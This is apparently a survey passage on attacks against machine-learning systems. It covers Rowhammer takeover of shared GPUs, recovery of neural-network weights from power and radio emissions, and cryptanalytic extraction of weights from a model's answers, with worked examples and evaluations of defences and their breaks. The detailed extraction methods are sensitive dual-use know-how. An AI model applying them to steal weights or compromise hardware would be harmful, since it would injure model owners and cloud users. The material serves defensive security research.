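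The other way used double flips, which ECC detected as intended. The attack still succeeded because the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down the programs on the card after such an error, and they can use the corrupted data until then. The remaining steps of the takeover take less than 1 millisecond. This version needs the IOMMU to be off, but it is easier to prepare because double flips are much more common.

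ECC did make the attack harder. With ECC off, completely taking over a computer with an A6000 took 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method. With ECC on, finding suitable errors took about four days, and the final attack took under two minutes. Four days gives an alert administrator time to notice, but renting a GPU for that long costs about $150 at the median price of $1.60 an hour, which would not deter many attackers.

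### Nvidia's second advice

The researchers told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and agreed to wait until 25 August to publish. Nvidia issued new guidance on 21 August, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a US consortium through which research institutions share computing power, summarised the guidance for its members. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU. It also advises customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. OSG told its members not to treat ECC as a complete defence, and said a driver update alone can't fully fix the problem.

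Using both defences blocks the takeover that relies on double flips, but not the crashes. A triple flip could still allow a takeover, but triple flips are rare. The researchers found only one on the A6000 with ECC on. For most owners, using both defences is a large improvement with little downside.

A sudden rise in corrected errors is a good sign of an attack, but the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. A triple flip doesn't cause the card to replace a row, so row replacements won't reveal it. Ordinary users can also read the counter, so an attacker can use it to detect flips. The researchers found it faster to detect them by timing their own program, which took longer to finish when ECC had corrected an error.

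Separating customers also helps. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate part of the memory, so no two customers have data in the same bank. Alternatively, a provider can rent out whole cards. The Next Web notes that this conflicts with the business of companies that rent out shared GPUs by the hour, because a card earns less with one customer than with several. Separation also offers little protection if the customer's own software is malicious, such as a package somebody downloaded without checking it.

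The evidence on data-centre products is encouraging but thin so far. The Toronto team found no flips when it ran GPUThor on several other GPUs, including cards with GDDR6X, an A30 with stacked memory (HBM), and newer cards with GDDR6. The older A10 had none either, although it has the same type of memory as the four vulnerable cards and is from the same generation. The researchers tested 1 GB on each card and can't tell whether the memory is sound or has a different defence that a better attack would defeat. GPUHammer had also produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM.

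Newer memory such as HBM3 and GDDR7 has ECC built into the chips and always on, so customers can't leave it off. But DDR5 also has built-in ECC, and researchers have still flipped bits in it. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which prevents an attacker from crashing other users' work. *GPUThor* argues that a triple flip would still allow a takeover on these GPUs, but nobody has yet produced such a flip on one of them.

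Researchers carried out all of these attacks. Sims, writing after GDDRHammer appeared, knew of no Rowhammer attack by criminals. The GPUThor team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026, which would make the attack much easier to copy.

A lasting repair requires new hardware. The same researchers suggest stronger ECC that can handle several flips at once, or refresh management and per-row counting in GPU memory. Each would add to the overhead of the existing ECC, which already reaches 10%. Designers now have good evidence that the attack works, but nobody has yet explored how much speed, bandwidth and storage the refresh and counting defences would take on a GPU.

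## Recovering a network's weights from power and radio emissions

An attacker who takes control of a GPU's memory, as in GPUBreach, can copy a model's weights. Someone who has only bought a camera or drone with a network inside can measure the power the chip draws or the radio waves it gives off. Smart card makers used masking to protect against such measurements long before anyone tried them on a neural network. But masking a network multiplies the computing resources needed to run it, and by November 2026 nobody had published an attack that recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from these signals.

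### Guessing one weight at a time

A network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding each result to a running total. The chip writes each new total into a register, which stores one number. In the simplest model of power use, the power needed for this write depends on how many of the total's binary digits are ones. In another common model, it depends on how many digits change when the new total replaces the old one.

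Correlation power analysis uses this link to test guesses about a weight:

1. The attacker gives the network many different inputs and records a trace for each.
2. For every value the weight might have, the attacker calculates what the new total would be for each input, and how much power it should take to store it.
3. The attacker compares these predictions with the traces and keeps the candidate that matches best.

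Suppose the running total is 3, the secret weight is 5, and the attacker has narrowed the candidates to 3, 5, 6 and 7. The last four columns below give the number of ones in the new total, written in binary, for each candidate. For example, a weight of 5 and an input of 2 would give a new total of 3 + 5 × 2 = 13, which is 1101 in binary and has three ones. The power readings are invented and include some noise.

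| Input | Measured power | Weight 3 | Weight 5 | Weight 6 | Weight 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 17 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Correlation with measured power** | | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The correct weight has the highest correlation, but the weight 7 is close because five noisy traces are too few to rule out a chance match. More traces would make the correct weight's lead more reliable.

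The attacker can now calculate the next running total and use the same traces to attack the next weight, recovering the weights in order. The first weight is often the hardest. If the total had started at 0, the predicted number of ones would have been the same for candidates 3 and 6 on every input, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end.

### Masking arrives late for networks

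In 1999, Kocher and two colleagues published the original form of power analysis, and other researchers proposed masking as a defence. Both were about encryption. Nearly two decades passed before Batina, Bhasin and colleagues asked, in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), whether side channels alone could reveal a neural network.

The final version of the paper *CSI NN* (2019) made the attack widely known. The team measured the radio emissions of small processors called microcontrollers. According to the team's later summary, *SCA Strikes Back*, they recovered information about the network's layers, neurons and weights using known random inputs and without needing the training data.

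*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) presented a masked network and was submitted while the earlier work was still a preprint. The network recognises handwritten digits, uses only +1 and −1 as weights, and runs on a reconfigurable chip. Aysu later helped to invent the defence against cryptanalytic extraction.

Dubey and colleagues could not simply reuse the masking from encryption chips, because it relies on sums that wrap around and a network's totals don't. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the chip splits it into a random number from the same range and a remainder. The remainder is negative only if the random number is above 200, which happens about 21% of the time. For a pixel with a brightness of 50, it is negative about 80% of the time. The remainder is supposed to look random, but its sign therefore reveals something about the pixel. The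 team handled the sign in a separate circuit designed to use the same power whatever the value, but that circuit still leaked measurably after about 40,000 traces.

*MaskedNet* is best known for an attack that needed only about 200 traces. The researchers ran that attack on the masked chip with its random-number generator switched off, which they treated as equivalent to an unprotected chip. They needed about 40,000 traces to attack the adding circuit of the original, unmasked design.

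With the generator on, the same kind of attack failed even with 100,000 traces. But a second-order attack, which looks for the combined effect of two shares, succeeded with about 3,700. The researchers ran it to check that their measurements were good enough, and stressed that their test board had unusually little noise. Still, an attacker who switched to this method needed only about 18 times as many traces as with the masking off. Masking also made the chip take 2.3 times as long to classify an image and use 2.7 times as many of its basic logic blocks.

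### Better masking and its price

The next design, described in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021), masked the whole network, including the sign. The paper measures overhead as chip area multiplied by running time. By that measure, the first version was 5.4 times the unprotected chip, and a faster adding circuit reduced this to 4.7. The figure for *MaskedNet* would be about 6.2, though the two projects started from different circuits.

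The 2021 design withstood ordinary attacks that used millions of traces. To make second-order attacks harder, the team also had the chip start each layer at a randomly chosen neuron, so the attacker no longer knew which moment in a trace corresponded to which weight. With this addition, the design withstood a second-order attack that used 3 million traces.

The team also tried a masked circuit that halved the product of area and time. It began to leak after 270,000 traces. That is much better than no protection, but an attacker who owns the device can collect that many traces in days or less.

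The masked chip that Lee and colleagues describe was developed at MIT. It has 64% more area than an unmasked version and uses 5.5 times the energy. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* reports that it remained secure against an attacker with more than 2 million traces. In a battery-powered device, the extra energy matters more than the extra area. If the network accounts for nearly all of the power use, masking would cut an 11-hour battery life to two hours.

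These overheads are far larger than the 3% to 10% slowdown from ECC on a GPU. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on energy to run networks in its delivery robots. A defence that raises energy use to 5.5 times that level would add $4.5 million a year. If the chance of a practical theft is 5% a year, the defence pays for itself only if a theft and the retrofit afterwards would together cost more than $90 million. Few companies would spend that much to protect a small network, so researchers have looked for cheaper defences.

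### A cheap substitute and how it failed

*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that reduces computation instead of adding to it. MAC stands for "multiply-and-accumulate", the basic step of a network, and pruning means leaving out steps that contribute little. The defence protects the first layer of an image-recognition network. The developer marks the pixels that matter most for accuracy, and the chip always processes those. The chip decides at random whether to process or skip each of the other pixels.

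This makes the same weight come up at a different moment in each trace, so the traces no longer line up. The attacker also doesn't know which pixels contributed to a running total, and so can't predict the next total. If ten optional pixels come before the weight under attack, any of 1,024 combinations may apply to a given trace. *MACPruning* reports minimal loss of accuracy and "negligible computational overhead".

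Less than a year later, in January 2026, *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can get around this defence by detecting which pixels are skipped. When the chip skips a pixel, it does no multiplication, so that part of the trace is shorter and has a different shape. The program also checks whether a pixel is important before deciding whether to skip it, which makes important pixels look different from optional ones that aren't skipped.

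The team wrote software that moves along each trace and labels every step as important, optional but processed, or skipped. The labels showed which pixels had gone into each total. The team then cut out the steps for the important pixels and joined them together. With the traces lined up again, they could use ordinary correlation power analysis.

They targeted seven weights in each of five neurons, of which five per neuron were important, and used at most 50,000 traces per experiment:

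- With the defence off, they recovered 34 of the 35 weights.
- With the defence on, the standard attack recovered only 3 of the 25 important weights.
- After they had sorted the traces, it recovered 24 of the 25, or 96%. The missing weight was the one they had also failed to recover with the defence off.

They even recovered all ten of the unimportant weights they had targeted. The processor still leaked information about each weight while handling the next one, so some of it ended up in the sections of trace they had kept.

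Rewriting the program so that important and optional pixels look the same when the chip processes them would not be enough. Casalino and colleagues point out that the attacker could still see when the chip skips a pixel, and that it never skips an important one. If the chip skips each optional pixel half the time, the chance that it processes a given optional pixel in all of 20 traces is about one in a million. An attacker who can reliably spot skipped pixels therefore needs few traces to work out which ones are important. The chip could do a dummy multiplication instead of skipping, but it would then lose the savings in time and energy that made the defence attractive.

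*Double Strike* describes a small experiment on five neurons, using a microcontroller running at about 7 MHz on a board made for side-channel research. The defence's original code was not public, so the team built their own version from the description. For each weight, they assumed that the attacker already knew all the earlier ones, and they left out the first weight of each neuron, so a complete attack would be harder. However, the argument about skipping depends on how the defence works, so it should apply to larger networks too.

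A company that had adopted MACPruning in 2025 would have lost almost no speed. The greater danger is that it might have relied on MACPruning and put off a stronger defence. MACPruning was new, whereas masking had faced 20 years of attacks on encryption chips before anyone applied it to networks.

### Attacks on Nvidia's small GPUs

A GPU's traces are harder to read than a microcontroller's, because a microcontroller is slow and does one thing at a time, while a GPU runs hundreds of calculations at once. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked two Nvidia products for robots and smart cameras, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano.

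The researchers removed the cooling block from each device, cooled the chip with a fan, and placed a small radio probe beside components near the chip. They assumed the attacker knows the network's architecture and has a second, identical device to practise on. On the practice device, they could load their own weights and find when in the trace each one leaked.

On the Jetson Nano, recovering weights from the first two layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image-recognition network, required up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to record. On the Orin Nano, up to 3 million traces and about a day of recording were enough for the first layer, where the weights were 8-bit integers.

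Recording took less time than calculating the weights, which took five or six minutes each on a desktop GPU. EfficientNet has millions of weights, and at six minutes each, a million would take one such GPU more than 11 years. The work is easy to divide, so 100 GPUs could calculate a million weights in about six weeks. *BarraCUDA* describes a full extraction as beyond the researchers' resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

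Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. A factory can do that by locking its doors, but a company that sells drones can't keep its customers away from them, and an attacker could be one of those customers. Nvidia's advice, like Intel's response on its server enclaves, therefore doesn't address the attackers that some users most need to worry about.

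*BarraCUDA* suggests shielding, added noise, masking and processing the weights in a random order, and warns that masking would slow the network down. It also describes a defence with almost no overhead. A network usually adds a fixed number, called a bias, at the end of each sum. If the chip starts the running total from the bias instead of zero, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 16-bit numbers, this raises the possible combinations from about 65,000 to more than 4 billion. The defence doesn't work for the 8-bit networks the team tested, because they store the bias in a different format.

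The attack had become much more efficient by March 2026. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) again attacked an Orin Nano, but while it used its Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the computation in modern networks. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, and 100,000 traces were typically enough. For one weight, a little over 10,000 were enough.

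Most of the gain came from better predictions. A GPU multiplies the same weight by many inputs at once, and *BarraCUDA* had modelled only one of these calculations and treated the rest as noise. *Kraken* added up the expected power of all 16 calculations that used the same weight. It then combined measurements from different moments when the chip used that weight again, a technique borrowed from attacks on masked encryption chips. Parallel processing makes a GPU hard to read, but it also gives an attacker more evidence about each weight. The researchers simplified the attack by setting some inputs to zero, so that each result depended on a single unknown weight.

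*Kraken* also tested whether an attacker could pick up useful emissions from a distance. The researchers placed an antenna 100 cm from an RTX 4090 consumer graphics card, behind a pane of glass, while the card ran a small language model. They assumed they already knew seven weights in a group of eight and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. This is clear evidence of a leak, but the researchers say that exploiting it is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it without masking. The paper reports no response from Nvidia.

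### The case for waiting

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that complete thefts will follow soon, though a designer who read only these attack papers might expect them. Three of the researchers had worked on both *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*, so they know what the attacks can do.

They simulated an attacker with perfect equipment, who learns exactly how many bits change at each step, with no noise at all. Even so, networks were far harder to recover than a key for AES, the standard encryption method:

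| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 attacked | 16 key bytes | Under 10 | Exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 | Copy with about the same accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 | Copy with about the same accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | 200,000 | Full extraction failed |

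VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have a similar number of weights, so the number of layers seems to matter much more than the size. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 cost more than $5,000 in computing. ResNet-18 is old and fairly shallow by current standards. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 more complex layers.

One cause is rounding. Many networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only about three significant digits. Suppose the running total is 512, the input is 2, and the candidates for the weight are 0.31 and 0.32. The new total would be 512.62 or 512.64, and the chip rounds both to 512.5. Both candidates then predict the same signal, so repeating the measurement with that input doesn't help. Qaiss and colleagues found that neighbouring candidates gave the same total about half the time at the second weight in a sum, and almost always at the later ones. In encryption, by contrast,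 a small change in the key scrambles the result, so an attacker can soon detect a wrong guess.

The other cause is that a network discards information as it reduces thousands of different pictures of cats to the single answer "cat". Correlation power analysis needs inputs that vary, but the values vary less in deeper layers, and many are zero. The team partly solved this by using realistic pictures instead of random pixels, and by choosing, for each weight, the part of the picture where the inputs varied most.

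Earlier experiments had partly avoided these problems by attacking networks with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that such networks represent trained ones poorly. When they drew weights from the range used in *BarraCUDA*, the computed values were too large for 16 bits by the fourth layer.

The team then added noise. To find a realistic level, it used random weights, gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights, and adjusted the simulation until the results resembled those of *BarraCUDA*. In this setup, the attack recovered about 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second from 12.24 million traces. When the team used a trained network and didn't give the attacker the earlier weights, the same number of traces yielded exact values for 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.7% in the second.

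On this evidence, a designer could reasonably decide not to mask a deep floating-point network yet. Masking would require several times the energy or chip area from the first day, while the best published attack would probably fail in the first layer. The attack may improve, as it did between *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*, and the simulated noise matches *BarraCUDA*, the older and less efficient version. But Qaiss and colleagues doubt that better equipment and more traces will be enough. They expect that stealing a full model in practice will require a new kind of attack, and the designer would probably see some of that work in print before thieves could use it.

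### Three ways a thief might need less

A thief may not need an exact copy. Qaiss and colleagues could not recover every weight of the small network exactly, even with 150,000 noise-free traces. But 5,000 traces gave them a copy that classified images about as well as the original. Many of the errors were tiny, and rounding removed their effect within a few steps. So a defence that only prevents exact recovery may not protect the owner's business.

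Noise also makes approximate copies much harder to obtain. In the simulation, 400,000 traces were enough to copy the small network at a noise level of 8, but 800,000 were not enough at a level of 16. The noise level in *BarraCUDA*'s measurements was estimated at 850 on the same scale.

An attacker could also recover only part of the network. The first layers are the easiest to recover, and the attacker can tell where the extraction starts to fail because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers and retrained the rest. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer labelled pictures they needed to match the original network's accuracy. The partial copies were also more useful for designing slightly altered pictures that fool the original network.

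*Kraken* describes another kind of partial theft. Many developers adapt a public language model by training a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA. A thief can download the public model and needs to extract only the added weights. Extracting each one is still difficult because an attacker can choose only the words given to the model, which turns each word into a fixed list of numbers. The attacker therefore can't set individual inputs to zero the way the researchers did with their image network.

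The third possibility is a network that uses integers. Qaiss and colleagues studied only floating-point numbers and say that integers may present fewer challenges, because much of the difficulty came from rounding. The Orin Nano results in *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* involved 8-bit integer weights, as did the network in *Double Strike*. Small devices often use integers to save memory and energy, and these devices are also the easiest for an attacker to buy and open. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for a small integer network in a product on public sale, unless the network is so cheap to train that it isn't worth stealing.

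A designer can more easily justify waiting for a demonstrated attack if the network will be out of date in two years than if it has to stay secret for ten. An encryption system can change its key regularly, which limits how many traces an attacker can collect for any one key. Dubey and colleagues point out that networks usually have no such mechanism. A camera sold in 2026 could still contain the same weights in 2031, especially if its owner refuses updates, and the owner can try every method that researchers publish in the meantime.

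## Calculating a network's weights from its answers

An attacker without access to the chip may be able to calculate a network's weights from its answers, a method called cryptanalytic extraction. It isn't a hardware attack, because it requires no probe, shared processor or flipped bit. But it gives the attacker the same weights as physical extraction, and secure enclaves don't prevent it, because it uses only answers the owner sends out on purpose.

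Defences have come late here too, although researchers tested two simple ones in 2016, before anyone could extract a deep network this way. The main attack appeared in 2020 and the first purpose-built defence in 2025. About a year later, another team found a way around that defence.

### How a bend in the output reveals a weight

The attack works on networks that use ReLU, the common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and its bias. If the total is positive, the neuron is on and sends the total to the next layer. If the total is negative, the neuron is off and sends zero.

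As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output changes in a straight line as an input changes. When a neuron switches, the line bends, and how sharply it bends depends on that neuron's weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this to attack networks with several layers in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They assumed the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input and sees the complete output, which the network calculates with 64-bit precision.

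Take a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two neurons:

- Neuron A computes *x* + 3*y* − 6.
- Neuron B computes 4*x* + *y* + 2.
- The output is 5 times what A passes on plus 2 times what B passes on.

The attacker knows the layout but none of the numbers. The first task is to find an input at which one neuron switches. The attacker picks a line through the possible inputs and measures the slope of the output at both ends. If the slopes differ, there is a bend somewhere between them, and the attacker keeps halving the stretch that contains it. Suppose this leads to *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, where A's total is exactly zero. The attacker then moves each input slightly up and down:

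| *x* | *y* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30 |
| 3.1 | 1 | 31.3 |
| 2.9 | 1 | 29.2 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 29.8 |

Raising *x* by 0.1 adds 1.3 to the output, but lowering it by 0.1 takes away only 0.8. The two changes would be equal on a straight line, so their difference, 0.5, measures the bend. For *y*, the changes are 1.7 and 0.2, so the bend is 1.5. Neuron B stays on throughout, so it contributes equally to both changes and cancels out of the difference. The attacker concludes that A's weight for *y* is three times the size of its weight for *x*.

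The actual weights could be 1 and 3 or 2 and 6, but the attacker doesn't need to know which, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving the multiplier that follows gives the same output. If the attacker chooses 1 and 3, the bias has to be −6, because A's total is zero at this point.

A weight of −3 for *y* would also have produced a bend of 1.5, so the attacker checks the sign by moving both inputs together. The output is 33 when both go up by 0.1 and 29 when both go down by 0.1, which is a bend of 2. That equals 0.5 + 1.5, so the two weights have the same sign. Weights with opposite signs would have partly cancelled and left a bend of 1.

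In a real network, the attacker doesn't know which neuron caused which bend, so they take readings at many bends and group them by ratio. In the example, one group would have the ratio 1 to 3 and the other 4 to 1. Neurons in later layers give ratios that vary from place to place, so the attacker can recognise their readings and set them aside.

The attacker still doesn't know whether A switches on as *x* and *y* rise or as they fall, because both produce the same bend. But the attacker now knows both neurons' ratios, so can change the inputs without changing B's total, for example by raising *x* by 0.1 and lowering *y* by 0.4. The output stays at 30, so A is off on that side. The opposite change gives 35.5, so A is on there.

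Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the next layer in the same way. This gets harder with depth. On average, half the neurons in a layer are off for any given input, so each reading covers only some of the next layer's weights and the attacker has to combine several readings. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, which can be enough to stop the attacker recovering the third. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov dealt with this by refining each layer before moving on to the next.

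Their largest network had about 100,000 weights and recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of test images. They extracted it in under an hour with about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

However, if a layer has more neurons than inputs, the attacker can't always change one neuron's total without changing the others. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov then had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 64 neurons has about 18 billion billion. A designer in 2020 could reasonably have thought that the attack wouldn't work on most useful networks.

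### Simple defences and the attacks that followed

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov suggested detecting the attack, adding noise to the calculation, or returning only the label, such as "cat", without any numbers. They wrote that any of these would easily break the attack as it stood, but they did not study defences.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) had already tested two defences, returning only labels and rounding the model's outputs, against earlier attacks on simpler models. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened attacks on some models, but it had no effect on regression trees, which predict a number through a series of yes-or-no questions. A company could adopt either defence without new hardware or retraining, though both are a drawback for customers who need to know how confident a model is.

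Later attacks needed less and less computation. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced the search through every combination of signs with a polynomial-time method. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies this method's work by a roughly fixed factor, but squares the number of combinations an exhaustive search has to try.

That did not yet give attackers a complete method for deep networks. The 2023 work determined the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but its experiments assumed the attacker already knew the sizes of the weights. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out that in practice nobody could recover those sizes much beyond the third layer. They found that this was mainly because some readings contained too little information to determine all of a neuron's weights, and because readings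 from later layers could be mistaken for readings from the layer under attack. After correcting for both problems, they extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons. For 73% of inputs, the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's.

Label-only attacks developed alongside this work. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure a slope, but can trace the boundary between the inputs that a network labels "cat" and those it labels "dog" by making small changes to an input and noting when the label changes. This boundary also bends where a neuron switches.

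*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes how quickly extracting weights from labels alone became practical. The first such attack, in 2024, took exponential time to determine the signs. A polynomial-time method followed in 2025, but its experiments on trained networks relied on information from inside the network. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues extracted trained networks using only labels. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and each copy gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Determining the signs usually needed no further queries, because the attack reused measurements taken to find the weights.

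Returning only labels defeated the 2020 attack, as its inventors had said it would. About six years passed before someone extracted a trained deep network despite that defence. A company that adopted the defence in 2020 would have gained several years of protection, but customers who wanted more than a label would have been worse off.

### Networks that recognise images

The early attacks worked on fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Many image-recognition networks are convolutional instead, which means they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture.

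In 2026, several teams extended the attack to these networks. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) recovered all the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small, well-known image-recognition network, in under 13 hours using only its labels. They also sped up the grouping of readings by neuron, cutting the time for one set of 2,000 readings from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute.

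The attack on LeNet-5 took about 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack that used the network's full numerical output needed about 164 million for the same layers. With the numbers hidden, the attack needed about 13 times as many queries, though the two attacks also differ in method. At 1,000 queries a second, 164 million would take about two days and 2.1 billion would take about 24 days. Returning only labels therefore helps, especially if the owner also limits how fast anyone can send queries.

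Keeping the architecture secret gives less protection. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, noticed that the recovered weights reveal it. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the picture, so all its weights outside that patch are zero. The pattern of zeros shows the size of the patch and how far it moves from one neuron to the next. They exactly identified the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few more queries.

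A company that hosts its own model receives every query, which gives it an advantage over the owner of a chip that leaks radio waves. It can notice a customer who sends millions of inputs that look nothing like photographs. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, but that takes effort and money. If the model runs inside a device, the attacker can buy one and query it in private for as long as the device works.

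### Rounding the answers

The 2020 attack depends on very small changes in the output, so rounding the output seems an obvious defence. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this in a student project at MIT, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*. Rounding each answer to the nearest 2<sup>−31</sup>, or about half a billionth, completely broke the original attack. It changed the answers by an average of about one part in 10 billion, too little for any customer to notice.

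However, an attacker who knows about the rounding can take larger steps. In the two-neuron example, a step of one millionth in *x* produces a bend of 0.000005, which rounding to three decimal places hides, but a step of 0.1 produces a bend of 0.5, which remains visible. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Noman and colleagues recovered models by measuring slopes over wider intervals in this way.

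The defender could round the answers more coarsely, which would force the attacker to take even larger steps. Larger steps are more likely to make another neuron switch and spoil the reading. But coarser rounding also makes the answers less useful to customers.

Networks that run on 16-bit numbers already round at every step, which hinders this attack as well as power analysis. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) tested extraction with 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. Earlier attacks had used only one of a network's outputs. Combining all the outputs improved the estimates without extra queries, most clearly at 32 bits. Abad and colleagues also tried wider intervals, but at low precision this could make the results worse, because the attacker could no longer reliably tell whether another neuron had switched. Low precision therefore still hinders attackers, and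 owners who wanted it for other reasons get this benefit without adding a separate defence.

### Training a network to resist extraction

*Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) presented the first defence designed specifically against cryptanalytic extraction. The attacker has to isolate one neuron at a time, so Kurian and Aysu trained the neurons in a layer to have similar weights, so that they would switch on and off together and the attacker would measure a mixture of them.

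Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures the network's errors. The defence adds a second term:

loss = prediction error + *λ* × (sum of squared differences between neurons' weights)

For neurons A and B in the earlier example, the sum is (1 − 4)² + (3 − 1)² = 13. Training now reduces both terms, which pulls the neurons' weights towards each other, and the setting *λ* controls how strongly. Kurian and Aysu applied the term mainly to the first layer, since an attacker who gets that layer wrong can't recover the next.

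They tested 13 small networks, seven trained on MNIST digits and six on random data. Without the defence, the attack extracted every network in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but with it, the attack had not succeeded after 48 hours. None of the digit networks lost as much as one percentage point of accuracy, and some became slightly more accurate. The defence did not make any of them slower to run.

Owners of existing networks have to retrain them to use the defence, and the right strength, *λ*, is hard to choose. It ranged from 10<sup>−9</sup> for several digit networks to 10<sup>−1</sup> for the widest networks trained on random data, a factor of 100 million, so a developer with a new network can't just copy a setting from the paper. The practical way to find one is to train the network, run the attack against it for a day or two, and start again with a higher *λ* if the attack succeeds. The resulting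 setting is known to work only against that attack.

Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence does not improve security in theory, because the attack still takes polynomial time. They also estimated the chance that a random input would turn on one of two neurons but not the other. For the two least similar first-layer neurons in one network, the defence cut this chance from 74% to 0.17%. That still leaves about one input in 590, and the attack on the unprotected version of that network used 5.7 million queries. An attacker also does not need to choose inputs at random.

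### Why similar weights were not enough

In the two-neuron network, suppose training has made B identical to A, so that both compute *x* + 3*y* − 6. They then switch at the same inputs, as the defence intends. At *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, a step of 0.1 gives a bend of 0.7 for *x* and 2.1 for *y*. Each reading mixes both neurons, but the ratio is still 1 to 3 because each neuron's weights have that ratio.

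Kurian and Aysu work through the same case in symbols and call the combined reading incorrect. But their formula simplifies to the correct ratio when the two neurons have equal weights. The attacker misses only the separate multipliers, 5 and 2, and doesn't need them, because one neuron with a multiplier of 7 gives exactly the same output as the original pair.

Giving the neurons similar but unequal weights doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can take smaller steps. If B computes 1.1*x* + 2.9*y* − 6 instead, its total at the same point is 0.2, so it is on but close to switching off. A step of 0.1 in *y* turns B off, and the attacker gets a wrong ratio of 1 to 3.36. With a step of 0.01, B stays on and the ratio is again 1 to 3.

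Wu and colleagues checked how often this mixing happens, using six digit-recognition networks that Kurian and Aysu had protected and released. They took small steps in 1,571 directions from each point where a neuron switched. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, they never saw two first-layer neurons switch together. With steps of 0.0001, it happened 15 times in about 300,000 attempts on one network and never on the other five. It happened in all six only with steps of 0.001, and then in at most 3.4% of attempts.

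The defence had instead worked by causing errors in the software that groups readings by neuron. The original software assigns two readings to the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios agree. For a digit network with 784 inputs, about ten matching ratios are enough, however much the others differ. Unrelated neurons rarely have that many matches, but neurons trained to be similar often do. In the widest protected network, the software made about 50,000 false matches and mixed up readings from all 64 first-layer neurons. It made no false matches in the unprotected version.

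Wu and colleagues wrote a stricter rule, SimBreak. For each pair of readings, it finds the single scale factor that best fits one to the other, then checks whether the bias and all the shared weights agree. In November 2026, they reported that SimBreak raised recovery of first-layer weight ratios from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with a largest error of about two parts in 10 million. They did not have to change the protected networks or see anything except their outputs.

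SimBreak is an adaptive attack, meaning one redesigned by someone who knows the defence in use. Kurian and Aysu had tested existing attack software and let it run 12 hours longer than earlier researchers had. The extra time could not expose the weakness because the software kept making the same grouping mistake.

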